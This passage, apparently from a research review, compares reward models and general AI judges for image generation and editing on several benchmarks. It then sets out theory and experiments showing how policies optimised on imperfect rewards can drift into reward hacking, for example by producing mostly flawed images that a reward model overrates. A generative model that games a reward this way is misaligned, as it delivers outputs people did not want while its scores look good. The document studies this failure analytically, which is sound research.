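The training data came from 80,000 existing preference pairs. Wang and colleagues also trained the same small model to copy the teacher's judgements without the human choices, so readers can see what the choices add. GenAI-Bench in this table consists of votes by visitors to a public website that compares generators.

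| Model | MMRB2, text-to-image | MMRB2, editing | GenAI-Bench, text-to-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 59.4% | 61.7% | 55.1% |
| Trained to copy the teacher | 57.4% | 65.6% | 59.3% |
| RationalRewards | 64.2% | 70.3% | 69.8% |
| Teacher (Qwen3-VL-32B) | 64.1% | 67.3% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 66.2% |

The copy scores below its teacher on all three tests, while RationalRewards equals or beats a teacher four times its size. The human choices therefore account for most of the improvement. Wang and colleagues describe RationalRewards as competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is fair for editing and for GenAI-Bench, but it trails by 6.3 points on MMRB2's text-to-image pairs.

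*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose the criteria. It takes two images together as input and first writes a rubric for the prompt, with a weight for each criterion and a description of what each grade means. It then grades both images from 0 to 4 on every criterion and adds up the weighted grades.

For a prompt asking for a red door with a sign that reads "OPEN", the rubric might give the sign's text a weight of 0.5, the door's colour 0.3 and realism 0.2. An image graded 4, 4 and 2 on these criteria scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6. An image with a misspelt sign but better realism, graded 2, 4 and 4, scores 3.0 and ranks lower. The weights would be different for a prompt asking for a misty landscape.

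As with RationalRewards, a larger model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) was shown the human choice and wrote the training examples. Kan and colleagues trained one model for generation and one for editing, each on about 31,000 pairs. The models first learned to imitate the examples, then underwent a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded them for getting the score difference on each criterion right. Imitation brought most of the gain in editing, where the 9-billion-parameter version's accuracy on MMRB2 rose from 64.4% to 73.8% after imitation and 75.4% after reinforcement learning. For text-to-image, the corresponding figures were 66.9%, 70.3% and 72.0%.

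### The ranking reverses on another benchmark

In August 2026, Kan and colleagues compared RubricRM with newer general models and older specialised ones on text-to-image pairs. The last column covers a cleaned subset of GenAI-Bench. Three experts relabelled the pairs, and the subset keeps only those where all three agreed with the original vote.

| Judge | Type | MMRB2 | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench, verified |
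|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general | 74.4% | 73.9% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | general, open | 72.7% | 66.2% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general | 70.8% | 65.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | general | 67.5% | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| RubricRM-9B | specialised | 72.0% | 74.1% | 84.5% |
| HPSv3 | specialised | 60.2% | 70.9% | 81.0% |
| PickScore | specialised | 57.6% | 70.0% | 79.2% |
| HPSv2 | specialised | 55.0% | 68.8% | 78.1% |

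PickScore, a 2023 model, trails Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 13 points on MMRB2 but leads it by four points on GenAI-Bench. The GenAI-Bench lead is just as large on the verified pairs, so noisy votes do not explain it.

Two differences between the benchmarks probably matter. First, GenAI-Bench appeared in 2024, so its images are closer in age than MMRB2's to PickScore's training images. Second, visitors to the voting site behind GenAI-Bench picked the output they liked better, much as PickScore's users had, and such overall votes mostly reflect aesthetics. MMRB2's annotators first graded each image for faithfulness to the prompt and for overall quality, and wrote down their reasons before choosing, which is similar to how general models judge. Relabelling GenAI-Bench under MMRB2's instructions would show how much of the reversal comes from the images and how much from the instructions.

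RubricRM does well on both benchmarks, though its training data may give it an advantage on MMRB2. That data includes pairs from EvalMuse-40K, a dataset of annotated generated images, and 39% of MMRB2's text-to-image pairs use EvalMuse prompts. MMRB2 uses only test prompts, so direct overlap is unlikely, but RubricRM would have trained on prompts in a similar style.

A newer general model is not always a better judge. In Kan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 scores 67.5% on text-to-image and 68.5% on editing, compared with 70.5% and 73.8% for GPT-5 in Hu and colleagues' test. The two teams used different instructions, but Kan and colleagues' instructions don't seem to be worse in general, because Qwen3-VL-8B scored slightly higher with them than in Hu and colleagues' test. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MMRB2 are identical to those for Gemini 3 Pro on both tasks. Kan and colleagues may have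 copied them from the earlier paper, so they are weak evidence about the newer model.

### Judging edits, and why some scores are below 50%

Two image-editing benchmarks are called EditReward-Bench. One comes from the EditReward project and the other from *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The *EditScore* benchmark has 3,072 pairs made with 11 editing models. Annotators worked in twos, discussing five edits of the same image before ranking them, with ties allowed. They ranked the edits separately for prompt following, consistency (whether everything that should stay the same did) and overall quality.

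Discussion helped most with consistency, since one person can easily overlook a slightly warped background. Annotators gave identical rankings 82.9% of the time when working alone and 95.0% of the time when working in pairs.

The EditScore reward models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL that Luo and colleagues trained on scores from GPT-4.1. Each model gives an edit two grades from 0 to 25, one for how well it follows the instruction and preserves the rest of the image, and one for visual quality. The final score is the geometric mean of the two grades, so a good grade on one can't fully make up for a very poor grade on the other.

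| Judge | Prompt following | Consistency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 66.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3% | 56.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.3% | 60.2% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.0% | 43.5% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 32.5% | 43.2% |
| EditScore-7B, one pass | 59.2% | 59.1% | 65.9% |
| EditScore-7B, average of four | 72.2% | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| EditScore-72B, average of four | 75.5% | 73.5% | 76.3% |

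Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 32.5% on consistency, far below the 50% that guessing would give. This is more likely because many of its scores tie than because it usually prefers the worse edit. Luo and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the preferred edit scores strictly higher, so ties count as mistakes, and whole-number grades often tie. If 35% of the pairs tied and the model guessed on the rest, it would score 0.65 × 0.5 = 32.5%. If half of the pairs tied, a score of 32.5% would mean that it was right on 65% of the others.

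Later results support this explanation. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, tested Qwen3.5-9B as a pointwise judge, and Kan and colleagues tested the same model pairwise:

| Test | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| EditScore's benchmark, prompt following | 44.0% | 79.5% |
| EditScore's benchmark, consistency | 30.8% | 60.6% |
| EditScore's benchmark, overall | 40.1% | 74.6% |
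| MMRB2, editing | 30.9% | 64.4% |
| MMRB2, text-to-image, with ties left out of the pointwise figure | 59.4% | 66.3% |

The gap is 30 to 36 points in the first four rows and 7 points in the last, the only row for which Bai and colleagues state that they excluded ties. The teams used different instructions, so the comparison isn't exact. But it would be very odd for a model to rank most pairs wrongly when it grades each edit alone and correctly when it sees both together.

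In the EditScore table, EditScore-7B's advantage over the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B may therefore come partly from giving fewer equal grades. Figures from different papers are even harder to compare. In Kan and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small general model with no preference training, reached 79.6% on overall quality by choosing between two edits. That is higher than any result in Luo and colleagues' table, including GPT-5's. Kan and colleagues also list EditScore-7B last among the specialised editing models, but they use its figures for a single pointwise pass, whereas the general judges saw both edits.

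Pointwise scoring doesn't have this problem if the scores are continuous. EditReward also scores one edit at a time, but on a continuous scale, and it reached 80.4% on overall quality in Kan and colleagues' test. A general model can produce continuous scores too. Su and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image was a good image of the prompt and used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

### Instructions, image order and repeated scoring

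The same general model can be a good or poor judge depending on how developers use it. Besides pointwise versus pairwise scoring, the evidence covers five settings.

Some judges favour whichever image is shown first. Hu and colleagues therefore show every pair in both orders and count each answer separately, so a judge that always picks the first image scores exactly 50%. The average can still hide a partial bias. Suppose a judge picks the same image in both orders on 60% of pairs and is right on 85% of those, but picks whichever image is shown first on the other 40%. Its accuracy is still 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 71%.

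**Score range.** When Luo and colleagues widened the scale from 0–10 to 0–25, overall accuracy rose from 69.1% to 70.5% for GPT-4.1, from 73.0% to 75.5% for GPT-5 and from 60.5% to 65.9% for EditScore-7B. On a 0–30 scale, it fell to 68.9% for GPT-4.1 and 62.9% for EditScore-7B. A finer scale allows fewer ties, but the models seem to use very fine scales less reliably. The margin of error on the 1,238 overall pairs is about 2.5 points, so the result for GPT-4.1 could be due to chance. Luo and colleagues chose the scale using the same benchmark, which slightly inflates the final figures.

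Asking the model to explain its reasoning before scoring raised accuracy by 1.0 point for GPT-4.1, 1.4 points for GPT-5 and 3.8 points for EditScore-7B.

Averaging scores over repeated passes raises EditScore-7B's accuracy from 65.9% with one pass to 71.4% with two and 72.7% with four. Most of the gain comes from the second pass, as one would expect if averaging mainly breaks ties. For example, two edits that both score 18 on the first pass may score 18 and 20 on the second. Pairwise judges gain much less from repetition. Hu and colleagues took a majority vote over nine judgements, which added about one point for the GPT and Gemini models and nothing for Qwen3-VL.

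Luo and colleagues report that their largest model, EditScore-72B, surpasses GPT-5, but it does so only when its scores are averaged over multiple passes. It scores 70.3% with one pass and 76.3% with four, compared with 75.5% for GPT-5 without averaging. The 0.8-point lead is well within the margin of error. In a second version of the table, in the paper's appendix, the lead is 0.3 points and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 66.1% instead of 62.1%.

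**Rubrics.** Bai and colleagues' model writes a list of yes-or-no questions for each image, then grades each image separately. Training raised its accuracy on MMRB2's text-to-image pairs from 59.4% to 67.9%, excluding ties. As with RubricRM, this gain reflects both the rubric and the training examples, so it doesn't show that adding a rubric to an untrained model's instructions would help as much.

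### The case for general judges

General models can check things that reward models rarely learn from preference data. MMRB2's text edits, for example, change the writing in a picture, so a judge has to read the old and new text and compare the new text with the instruction. Gemini 3 Pro judges 84.6% of these pairs correctly, and GPT-5 83.3%. General models also need no specialised training, and the developer can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt.

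Preference training can also weaken these abilities. Su and colleagues tested this by pairing one image with a correct and an incorrect description and checking whether the model scored the correct one higher. Because both descriptions are paired with the same image, its beauty can't influence which one scores higher.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (ImageReward set) | 56.6% | 66.8% |
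| Matching descriptions, average of all tests | 89.4% | 76.5% |
| Who does what to whom (Winoground) | 83.4% | 66.9% |
| Positions of objects (WhatsUp) | 97.0% | 85.9% |

HPSv3 began as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the loss occurred during preference training. Su and colleagues think the two images in an ordinary pair usually differ in both beauty and correctness, so a model can learn to choose by beauty alone. The older specialised models ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 do even worse, scoring between 50% and 52% on the positions of objects, which is no better than guessing.

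The loss can be at least partly avoided. Su and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on pairs of which about a quarter had one image and two descriptions. It scored 66.3% on the ImageReward set, close to HPSv3, and did much better at image understanding than the other preference-trained models they tested.

### The case for specialised models

General judges are weakest on small visual changes. In Kan and colleagues' pairwise test on EditScore's benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B all scored about 88% on prompt following (whether an edit did what the user asked) but only 67% to 72% on consistency (whether it damaged anything else). RubricRM-9B scored 88.6% on prompt following and 79.7% on consistency. Specialised training therefore added about eight points on consistency over the best general judge, but almost nothing on prompt following.

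Specialised models also misjudge some edits. Luo and colleagues describe an edit that slightly smoothed a man's skin in response to a request to make him handsome. EditScore detected no difference and gave it 0 out of 25. Another instruction was to remove a radiator and turn a cat brown. The edit removed the radiator but left severe orange artefacts on the cat, and EditScore still gave the edit 22.

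Speed is a stronger argument for a small model. Each training step in Luo and colleagues' work needs 576 queries to the reward model. EditScore-7B with four passes processes them in about 18 seconds on eight H100 graphics processors, roughly a fifth of the step's total time. On four such processors it scores 16.2 edits per second, compared with 1.6 for the 72-billion-parameter version, which is only 3.6 points more accurate. Luo and colleagues consider proprietary models too expensive to query at this scale.

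Pairwise judging requires many more judgements than pointwise scoring. A group of 24 images needs 24 pointwise scores, but comparing every image with every other takes 276 judgements, or 552 if each pair is judged in both orders. A developer can compare only some of the pairs, but the ranking will be less precise. A general model's high pairwise accuracy is not the accuracy a developer gets by asking it to score each image separately during training.

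The third argument is calibration, meaning whether the same grade stands for the same quality each time. According to Wang and colleagues, general models may give two similar images quite different grades from one query to the next, and preference training makes the grades steadier. Pair accuracy only partly detects this noise, but its effect shows up in training runs. Preference training can also cause a calibration problem. Bai and colleagues found that the Bradley–Terry objective kept rewarding a wider gap between two images' grades even after the model had ranked them correctly, so the grades drifted towards the ends of the scale. They avoided this by rewarding a grade only for being on the correct side of the other image's average grade by a set margin.

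### How much depends on who made the benchmark

A specialised reward model often scores highest in its own developers' paper. *EditReward* reports that its model scored 65.7% on the editing part of GenAI-Bench, compared with 59.6% for GPT-5, and 63.6% on AURORA-Bench, another editing benchmark, compared with 50.8% for GPT-4o. On MMRB2, which a different team built, GPT-5 scored seven points higher than EditReward.

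Some of these differences come from copying figures between papers. On GenAI-Bench's editing pairs, Wang and colleagues list RationalRewards at 80.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 78.9% and EditReward at 65.72%. EditReward's own paper gives the same 65.72%. If Wang and colleagues took the figure from there, the EditReward and RationalRewards scores may follow different rules for ties, and the 14-point gap between them may be much too large.

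A reward model can also score poorly on its own developers' benchmark. On the two-image comparisons in EditReward's benchmark, Kan and colleagues measured 56.5% for EditReward and 80.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. RubricRM learned editing from EditReward's training data, yet it leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 1.4 points on EditReward's full benchmark, compared with 4.0 points on EditScore's. Most of the 4.0-point lead comes from consistency, which suggests that RubricRM learned to detect unwanted changes, not just to copy the habits of one group of annotators.

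## What theory says accuracy can and cannot guarantee

Clean labels and recent images make an accuracy figure more trustworthy, but theory gives three reasons why a policy trained on the score could still turn out badly. Training changes the images that the reward model has to score. Accuracy does not measure how far apart two scores are. Methods like Flow-GRPO rescale the scores within each group, so tiny differences can affect the policy as much as large ones. Most of this theory is about language models, and only some of it carries over to image generators.

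### A small test error can hide a bad policy

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, asked when a small error in the reward model is enough to guarantee a good policy. They work with three quantities:

- $D$ is the distribution of outputs on which developers train and test the reward model. For image generators, an output is an image together with its prompt.
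- $\epsilon$ is a limit on the reward model's error, which is the average gap between its score and the true reward over $D$, as a fraction of the true reward's range.
- Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. It runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

They call $D$ safe if every reward model whose error is within $\epsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit $L$, and unsafe otherwise.

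Their first result is that if $D$ gives every possible output nonzero probability, a small enough $\epsilon$ makes $D$ safe. When training includes a penalty such as the KL divergence, the theory guarantees only that the trained policy has lower regret than the original generator.

The catch is how small $\epsilon$ must be. For a task with one decision per prompt, their bound is roughly

$$\epsilon < \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot D_{\min} \cdot L$$

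where $D_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest output. (Another factor, at most 1, can make the limit stricter.) If the rarest kind of image makes up one in 10,000 test images and the regret limit is 0.1, the average error must stay below 0.0007% of the reward's range. If every distinct 512 × 512 picture counts as its own output, $D_{\min}$ is smaller than one divided by a number with almost 1.9 million digits. A cleverer proof would not help much, because the bound is tight up to a factor of √2.

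The other results fix $\epsilon$ in advance. Suppose the outputs of some bad policy have a total probability below $\epsilon$ in $D$. A reward model can give these outputs the top score and score everything else correctly. Its average error is then below $\epsilon$, but the bad policy is optimal for it, so $D$ is unsafe. This can still happen with a penalty on moving away from the original generator, but the bad outputs must be even rarer in $D$, because their false scores must be high enough to outweigh the penalty.

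Collecting different data may not help either. If there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies with no outputs in common, every possible $D$ is unsafe. For example, if $\epsilon$ is 1%, 100 such policies are enough. The total probability of their outputs under $D$ can't exceed 100%, so at least one policy's outputs have a probability of 1% or less.

One of the theorems assumes a procedure close to the one developers of image generators use, in which they sample pairs from the original generator, fit a Bradley–Terry reward model and train with a KL penalty. The data are then unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad output that the original generator produces rarely enough. Lukas Fluri, summarising the paper on the forum LessWrong, expects language models to meet this condition because they give almost all possible responses a tiny probability. Image generators very likely meet it too.

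These worst-case results prove that a harmful reward model with a small error exists, but not that ordinary training would produce it. Lukas Fluri points out that deep learning often does better than the worst case. A network that generalises sensibly from the images it has seen will not give arbitrary scores to new ones.

High pair accuracy also does not guarantee that the reassuring theorem applies. The theorem requires scores close to the true reward, and a model can order every pair correctly with scores that are far from it.

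### When one image in a thousand is exploitable

A small calculation shows how a rare mistake can take over. When a developer trains with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the policy that maximises the objective has a known form:

$$p^*(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,c)/\beta\big)$$

It multiplies the original probability of each image by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Suppose that 0.1% of the original generator's images have some flaw that the reward model likes, that their scores are all higher than the rest by a gap $\Delta$, and that all other images score the same. Their share of the optimal policy's output is

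$$\frac{0.001\, e^{\Delta/\beta}}{0.001\, e^{\Delta/\beta} + 0.999}$$

| Gap in proxy reward | Share of flawed images at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 2β | 0.7% |
| 5β | 13% |
| 7β | 52% |
| 10β | 96% |

The flaw would be hard to detect with a held-out test. If developers draw test pairs from the same generator, about two in 1,000 contain a flawed image. Getting both wrong lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, while the sampling error on 1,000 pairs is nearly three points. A test with 500 pairs has a 37% chance of containing no flawed image.

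The gap can be small. If the KL weight β is 0.1, a gap of ten times β is one point, which on the Bradley–Terry scale means only a 73% chance that people prefer the flawed image.

A real training run may not reach the end point that the formula describes, because developers usually stop earlier. The policy must also generate flawed images before training can reinforce them. With 24 images per group, as in Flow-GRPO, about one group in 42 contains a flawed image, so a run with thousands of groups would produce many. If the other 23 scores in the group are nearly equal, the flawed image gets an advantage of about 4.8, the highest possible in a group of that size.

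A reward model that gives excellent images high scores limits the damage from overrating flawed ones. If the best 1% of ordinary images score 8β above the rest, the flawed images' share at the optimum falls from 96% to 42%.

### Accuracy ignores the size of score differences

Any increasing transformation of the scores, such as cubing them, preserves the order of every pair and therefore the accuracy, but it can change which policy is best. Suppose policy A always makes images that score 2, while half of policy B's images score 0 and half score 3. A has the higher average, 2 compared with 1.5. After cubing, A averages 8 and B averages 13.5. Training would therefore favour A with the original scores and B with the cubed scores, even though both versions of the reward model have the same accuracy.

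In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how the size of score differences affects the speed of training. They measured these differences by reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's outputs for the same prompt (the square of the score spread). Accuracy and reward variance are independent, since a reward model can order all outputs correctly while giving them nearly equal scores.

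To see why this slows training, take a policy with only two possible outputs, which it makes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. The slope of the average reward with respect to the parameter that controls $p$ is

$$p(1-p)\,(r_1 - r_2)$$

If two outputs each have a probability of 50% and their scores differ by 1, the slope of the objective is 0.25. If the scores differ by 0.001, the slope is 0.00025, and each update moves the policy a thousandth as far. The objective is then almost flat, even though the reward model ranks the two outputs correctly.

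Razin and colleagues proved three main results for language models:

1. The time until the average true reward rises by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. Low variance keeps the slope small, and they show that the slope can't recover quickly, because its rate of change is small as well.
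2. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that teaches arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that teaches fast. The inaccurate model gives one good output a much higher score than everything else and orders the rest wrongly. With 100 possible outputs, it gets at most 2% of pairs right.
3. The better reward model depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to output A, and another only to output B, and both outputs are good. A policy that already makes A fairly often but almost never B learns quickly from the first model and slowly from the second.

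For image generators, an example of the third result would be a reward model that mostly separates legible from illegible lettering. It would give similar scores to all images from a generator that never produces legible text, but it could work well for training a stronger generator.

These results don't show that accuracy is harmful. The second result holds at almost any combination of accuracies, so training can be fast with an accurate reward model and slow with an inaccurate one. The argument about speed also doesn't apply to best-of-N, which generates N images and keeps the one with the highest score. That choice depends only on how the reward model ranks the images, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

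### Experiments on reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, in place of human judgement to provide the true reward. They also trained five reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. The five differed in the share of prompts, from 0% to 100%, for which both answers came from the policy itself. For the other prompts, the answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models.

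They also built a sixth reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance by taking ArmoRM's scores and shrinking them by a factor of 1,000 on half the prompts. They put all the models on a common overall scale before training.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with policy outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
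| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with shrunken scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. During roughly the first full pass over the prompts, one of the imperfect models beat training directly on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell. Accurate models tended to reach a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the original policy.

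After half a pass over the prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they come from only six reward models. The 95% interval around 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. In four repeats with a smaller policy, the correlation with variance was only 0.26 to 0.41. The sixth model is artificial, and its perfect accuracy and slow progress lower the correlations for accuracy.

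Among the five ordinary models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own outputs fall together, so the experiment can't separate their effects within this group. Ranking the models by accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs nearly reverses their order. Razin and colleagues report that models with high accuracy on those outputs but low accuracy on the policy's outputs worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking. This may be the most useful finding for a developer, because most published accuracy figures are measured on other generators' outputs.

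A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. The table gives the increase in true reward for each combination. The number under each reward model's name is its score on RewardBench, which measures pair accuracy on text.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
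| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model changes with the policy, as the theory predicts. But the most accurate model on RewardBench came first for four of the six policies, including all three larger ones, although its lead in the last row is within the variation between runs. A developer who picked the most accurate model would have done quite well.

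RM-Gemma-2B shows the risk of relying on reward variance alone. It had the highest reward variance for all six policies, and its own score rose the most every time. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' outputs, and the true reward rose the least in four of the six cases.

How much of this applies to images? The first theorem assumes a policy that picks one token of text after another, which diffusion and flow models don't do. Part of the argument is more general. For any policy and any one prompt, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

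$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \;\le\; \text{std}(r)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x \mid c)\|^2}$$

so a small score spread limits the slope for an image generator too, unless the last factor is very large. The minimum training time has no such simple extension. Whether variance matters in practice for image generators is a question for training runs like those of Luo and colleagues.

### Group normalisation and score noise

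The flat-objective argument assumes that the algorithm uses the scores at their original size. Flow-GRPO doesn't, because its group normalisation removes their scale, as two groups of four images show:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, narrow group | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.804 |
| Scores, wide group | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Advantages, both groups | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |

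A reward model with compressed scores would therefore not slow Flow-GRPO in the way Razin and colleagues describe, as long as the small differences between scores are correct.

They may not be. Let $s$ be the spread that the scores would have without noise, and let $n$ be the score noise, the standard deviation when the reward model scores the same image repeatedly. If both follow normal distributions, the reward model puts two images from the group in the same order as its noise-free scores with probability

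$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{s}{n}$$

| Spread divided by noise | Pairs in the noise-free order | Share of the variance in advantages that is noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 1% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 80% |

If the score noise is 0.001, it makes up 44% of the variance in the narrow group's advantages and less than 0.01% in the wide group's. After group normalisation, noise's share of the variance therefore depends on the score spread relative to the score noise.

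A held-out test can miss this because its pairs are often easier. Suppose the spread and the noise are both 1. The reward model then orders 75% of random pairs within a group as it would without noise, compared with 98% of test pairs if those pairs come from generators of different strength and their noise-free scores differ by 3. As training makes the images for each prompt more alike, the spread falls but the noise doesn't, so the updates become less reliable.

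An experiment in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) fits this account. With a noisy Bradley–Terry-style reward, removing the division by the standard deviation made the text better and more varied. With sparse, noise-free rewards, removing it made little difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language-model agents, derives a lower bound on the error in the estimated gradient that is proportional to the noise variance divided by the reward variance. Halving the standard deviation of the rewards at constant noise quadruples this bound.

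Judges that grade in whole numbers have a related problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, shows that when one of eight outputs scores a single step above seven equal ones, it gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, as if it had succeeded and the other seven had failed. An image judge that gives seven images 18 out of 25 and one image 19 would produce the same advantages.

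Specialised models such as HPSv3 normally give an image the same score every time, so their score noise is close to zero. They still have errors unrelated to quality, such as slightly higher scores for one background colour. Normalisation amplifies these errors too, and they may do more harm than random noise, because noise partly averages out over many updates while a fixed bias keeps pushing the policy in the same direction.

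Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the amplification of small differences an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking in image generators. They attribute it to the division by the score spread in the gradient. However, the score differences in the same formula shrink along with the spread, so a group with closely spaced scores gets updates about as large as a group with widely spaced scores, when it should get smaller ones.

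Wang and colleagues' remedy is to compare the images in each group two at a time and use each image's win rate as its reward. Win rates are more spread out than raw scores, but the method then divides by their standard deviation, which cancels that gain, so even a judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce advantages of normal size. Pairwise comparison helps if the judge is better at choosing between two similar images than at scoring each one separately. Wang and colleagues also argue that it is, which is quite plausible.

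Other remedies change the normalisation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that the variant Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Small reward differences then have small effects, so a flat objective becomes a concern again. The batch-wide division that Ban and colleagues use at least makes the reward model's overall scale irrelevant.

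*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger version on image generators. Its method raises each difference from the group mean to a power above 1 and normalises over the batch. With a power of 2, a difference ten times larger counts a hundred times as much. The paper compared this method with DanceGRPO, which is similar to Flow-GRPO, using the same rewards and settings. On GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects, counts and colours are present, the 12-billion-parameter generator FLUX.1-dev scored 0.67 with the new method and 0.54 with DanceGRPO. The much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.53 and 0.51.

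Both runs used the same reward models, with the same accuracy, so the algorithm alone can make a large difference to the result. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the method changes both the power and the normalisation. Sun and colleagues also suggest leaving out prompts whose images get nearly equal scores, which a developer can do without changing the algorithm.

### How far to optimise with a limited number of comparisons

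Optimising an imperfect reward often helps at first and does harm later. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found this pattern in a wide range of simulated tasks and derived an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the decline. Their rule doesn't account for the amount of preference data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured a similar rise and fall in language models, but found no clear law for how it depends on the amount of data.

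Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their model, the true rewards of all possible outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the outputs relevant. The developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy move by a KL divergence of at most $K$. The average true reward can then rise by at most

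$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

One term in the minimum is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, the most that even a policy optimized on the true rewards could gain without moving further from the original. The other term comes from the data, since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about other outputs, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The best of many normal draws rises very slowly with the number of draws.

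Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence should grow in line with $\ln(pM)$. A smaller divergence leaves information in the data unused, while a larger one brings no further gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

The returns to more data are small. Ban and colleagues used roughly 5 million votes, about 37 times as many as ImageReward's 136,892 pairs. The larger dataset would raise the ceiling by 13% if every output were relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$), and by 28% if $p = 0.001$.

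The experiments used a text reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained much smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues found the highest true reward that best-of-N could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for one based on $\sqrt{M}$. A curve based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so returns clearly diminish, but the exact formula is still uncertain.

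The experiments involved no policy training or human preferences, and the outputs were text. A developer of image generators would also have trouble applying the rule, because nobody knows $p$ for a real generator.

A more basic limit is that the rule can allow a policy that produces mostly flawed images. If $pM$ is 1,000, the rule suggests a KL divergence of about 7, but the policy in the earlier example, which produces flawed images 96% of the time, has a KL divergence of only 6.4. The proof that the ceiling is reachable uses a proxy that gives an average score to any output that appears in no comparison. A neural network extrapolates instead, and may give a very high score to a kind of image absent from its training data.

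## Experiments in language models where the true reward is known

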